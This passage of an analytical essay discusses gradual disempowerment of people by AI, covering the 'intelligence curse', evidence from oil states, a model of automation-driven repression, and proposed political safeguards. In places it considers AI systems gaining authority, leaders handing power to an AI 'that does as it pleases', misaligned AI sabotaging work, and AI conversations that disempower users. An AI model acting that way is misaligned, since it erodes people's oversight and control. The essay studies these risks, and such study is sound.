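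Feedback can also die out. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence over the economy, and every loss causes another half as large somewhere else. The losses would shrink and add up to 20 units. If every loss caused another of the same size, they would continue until people had no influence left. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or an energy shortage could interrupt that progress, though a war could also push governments to automate their armies faster.

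### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by asking why governments and large companies look after people. Their answer is that people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power by voting them out or rebelling.

Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises the taxes a pupil later pays by $15,000. Even a ruler who cares only about revenue will fund it. If AI does all the work, the pupil never pays the extra tax, and schooling becomes a pure expense. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". Parents may still want a human teacher, but that doesn't help unless someone has a reason to pay for one.

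The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine think AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries. Even an oil state also needs people as soldiers and officials, but AI might replace them too.

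One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. These shares are easy to track. But Norway is one of the world's strongest democracies, so a high share alone would not show that citizens had lost influence.

The most important thing the comparison leaves out is voting, which doesn't require a job. Pensioners have a great deal of influence in many democracies although few of them work. But they live among workers, soldiers and officials whom the government still needs, and who would resist if it stopped holding elections. If the government needed none of these people, pensioners' influence would depend much more on whether those in power chose to respect their votes.

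### What oil has done to democracy

Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries that discovered oil became less democratic afterwards, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Norway fits this pattern. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

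Poverty is not inevitable in undemocratic oil states either. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to cite Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty because the state relies on oil revenue.

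Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies, built welfare states to keep the population calm. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Omanis also became healthier without gaining the power to replace their sultan. If AI states followed Oman's example, people could live well and still be politically powerless.

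Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Many oil states were undemocratic before anyone drilled there, so a simple comparison with other countries can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies had previously collected. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI could depend heavily on whether its profits go to governments or stay with companies.

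Oil might also hinder democracy for a reason unrelated to taxes on work. Von Knebel describes a theory in which the rich accept democracy more readily if they can move their wealth abroad, because this limits how much voters can tax them. Nobody can move an oil field, so its owners have more to fear from voters. It is less clear how the theory applies to AI, because a data centre can't easily leave the country, but its owner can copy a model to another data centre in seconds.

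The evidence from oil suggests that income that doesn't depend on citizens' work is dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak, which is a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine make. But Norway is a weak test of full automation, because its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. It shows that a democracy can handle a large income from oil, which is much easier than handling full automation.

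### When governments would choose repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a government that acts only for the owners of capital and fears a workers' revolt. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but nobody knows exactly how many are needed, and each worker has a slightly different idea of how strong the government is.

A worker who stays at home keeps her wage, w. If she joins, she bears a cost, c, and gets a benefit, b, only if the revolt succeeds. These payoffs imply that the workers will bring down any government that can survive only if fewer than a certain share of potential rebels join:

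$$\theta^*=1-\frac{w+c}{b}$$

If w is 40, c is 10 and b is 100, the share is 50%. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the benefit of winning grows with the income from capital per worker. If automation doubles that benefit to 200 and leaves wages unchanged, the share rises to 75%, so some governments that were safe before would now fall. Workers become more likely to revolt because they would gain more by winning, even though none of them is poorer.

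The government can limit automation, share some of the wealth or repress the workers. Sharing gets more expensive as automation advances, because the gap between owners and workers grows. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, since an army and police force are expensive however large the gap is. Suppose repression costs 10% of output. If sharing enough to prevent a revolt costs 3%, the government shares. If automation later raises the cost of sharing to 15%, the government switches to repression, and it can then automate further because it has less reason to fear the workers.

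In the long run, the model economy ends in repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. This is true even if firms can create new tasks for people. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners of capital eventually support a coup.

A government could also keep sharing if AI made revolt nearly hopeless, because small concessions would be enough to prevent one. But it would then have little reason to share more.

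This account of how automation could turn a government against its people depends on its assumptions. A government that answers to workers as well as owners would choose differently, and if the cost of repression rose as quickly as the cost of sharing, a government might never switch from sharing to repression. Governments have also responded to similar protests in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

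### Rule by a few or by nobody?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose political influence once nobody needs their work, but he doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies, and if developers have solved alignment, he sees no reason why these people would let themselves be pushed aside. There are few enough of them to make a deal, and they would interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

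Kulveit replies that people at the top of a large institution often serve it more than they control it. A chief executive who stopped automating because she worried about human influence might soon lose her job to someone willing to continue. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pressure on companies that replace managers with AI. Companies can hand over authority even if nobody wants to, because keeping it would put them at an immediate disadvantage. Later, essential services may depend so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse.

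A small advantage can become decisive over time. Suppose one company has people review its agents' major decisions and grows 8% a year, while a rival skips the review and grows 12%. If they start at the same size, the rival will be about three times as large after 30 years.

Another of the paper's authors argues that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to an AI that does as it pleases. Rulers who refused might fall behind those who accepted. Davidson answers that a ruler with aligned AI could leave power to a system that shared her aims. The author replies that AI that protects human interests may perform much worse, so people might know how to build it and still not use it.

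In the near future, rule by a few people seems more likely to me than rule by automated institutions, because existing AI systems have owners whose claims courts and governments recognise. Most people would lose their influence either way, so the difference may matter less to them than the debate suggests. It matters more for how they could respond, because they could threaten, persuade or outlive a small group of rulers, but might have nobody to negotiate with if power had passed to automated institutions.

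Davidson also finds the argument more convincing as an account of how a few people could gain power without plotting to. According to Qureshi's summary of her views, the researcher Rose Hadshar likewise thinks that growing inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could concentrate power as dangerously as a coup. These changes could reinforce each other, because people who have lost economic power are less able to resist.

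### Would anyone see it coming?

Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them before they lost control. Leaders would have strong reasons to want such advisers, and an AI that has to be truthful when someone can check its answers might also be truthful when nobody can. One reply is that leaders already often choose bad human advisers when good ones are available. Ordinary users of Claude also gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them, which suggests that demand for unwelcome truths may be limited. Davidson concedes that advisers might keep everyone from dying but fail to prevent a much worse future for humanity.

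He also thinks society can wait and respond to problems as they appear, because a gradual loss would be visible for years, whereas a sudden takeover leaves no time to react. By then people would understand the problem better and could have millions of AI systems researching it. He suspects that moderately misaligned AI would not last long, because those systems would either fix the misalignment or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

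This is a strong argument for expecting better solutions later, but it requires that people can still carry them out. In the buyers' union example, the members fully understand their problem by the second round, but they have half as much money to solve it. The loss may also be hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could give up authority through changes too subtle to detect in time. It adds that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment before they can look for it. California's new employment laws show that legislatures can respond early, but the state's legislature passed them while employers still needed most workers.

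### Is it bad to hand decisions to a better decision-maker?

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, but Davidson thinks it could be a great improvement. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He argues that if an aligned AI is better at getting people what they want, handing it decisions could increase their effective control, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

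Kulveit answers by asking whom the AI is aligned with. He assumes that AI systems will do what their developers want and settle conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. This leaves open what a government's AI should do when the president, the legislature and the public want different things. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up merely approving the AI's decisions. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Most citizens lose power in both cases, even though the AI does what somebody thinks it should.

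Davidson replies that an AI aligned with the state should pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people, and that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. These representatives would help if they had some power over government decisions. A citizen's AI could write an excellent objection to a new law without changing anything if the government had no reason to listen.

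Davidson's case for handing decisions to AI is strong if the arrangement passes the test for delegation. If the arrangement fails, people would have lost power even if every decision was excellent. Some might still think the exchange was worth it, but if citizens had also handed over the courts, no institution could check the AI on their behalf.

The loss also looks smaller if people had little power to begin with. Even now, a majority of citizens might fail to shut down a particular data centre, because its owners have legal protections. It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI future with a perfect democracy. But a large and determined majority can usually change the law, and people could lose that ability.

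### Political safeguards

Several proposals are meant to take effect while governments still need people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to pass one. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, taxes that don't favour machines over workers, action against monopolies and more secure elections. Unions would weaken as agents took over their members' jobs, so they would help most early on. Action against monopolies could stay effective for longer, because it limits how much any one company can spend on politics whether or not people still work.

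*Automation and Political Power* suggests spreading the sources of people's income so that no single ruler could cut it off. Each country might pay something to every person on Earth, or many independent funds might make the payments. If 20 funds each provided 5% of someone's income, losing one would lower it by only 5%. If the funds were all in one country, they would offer less protection, since its government could seize them all at once.

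Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. An oversight law that covered the police and the army would keep people in positions where they could refuse an unjust order, and that ability may be the hardest protection to replace. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Delegates could help citizens keep up with automated institutions, but a citizen who couldn't judge her delegate's work would be as vulnerable as someone with an adviser she can't check. Hadshar puts more weight on checks and balances and on improving society's ability to find out what is true, because these would help against both a coup and a gradual loss of influence.

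Most of these measures have a cost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries to evade them more as that cost rises. They regard limits on AI as temporary protection and write that nobody yet has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If only some countries adopted such limits, the others might grow faster, and the countries where people had the least power could end up with the strongest economies.
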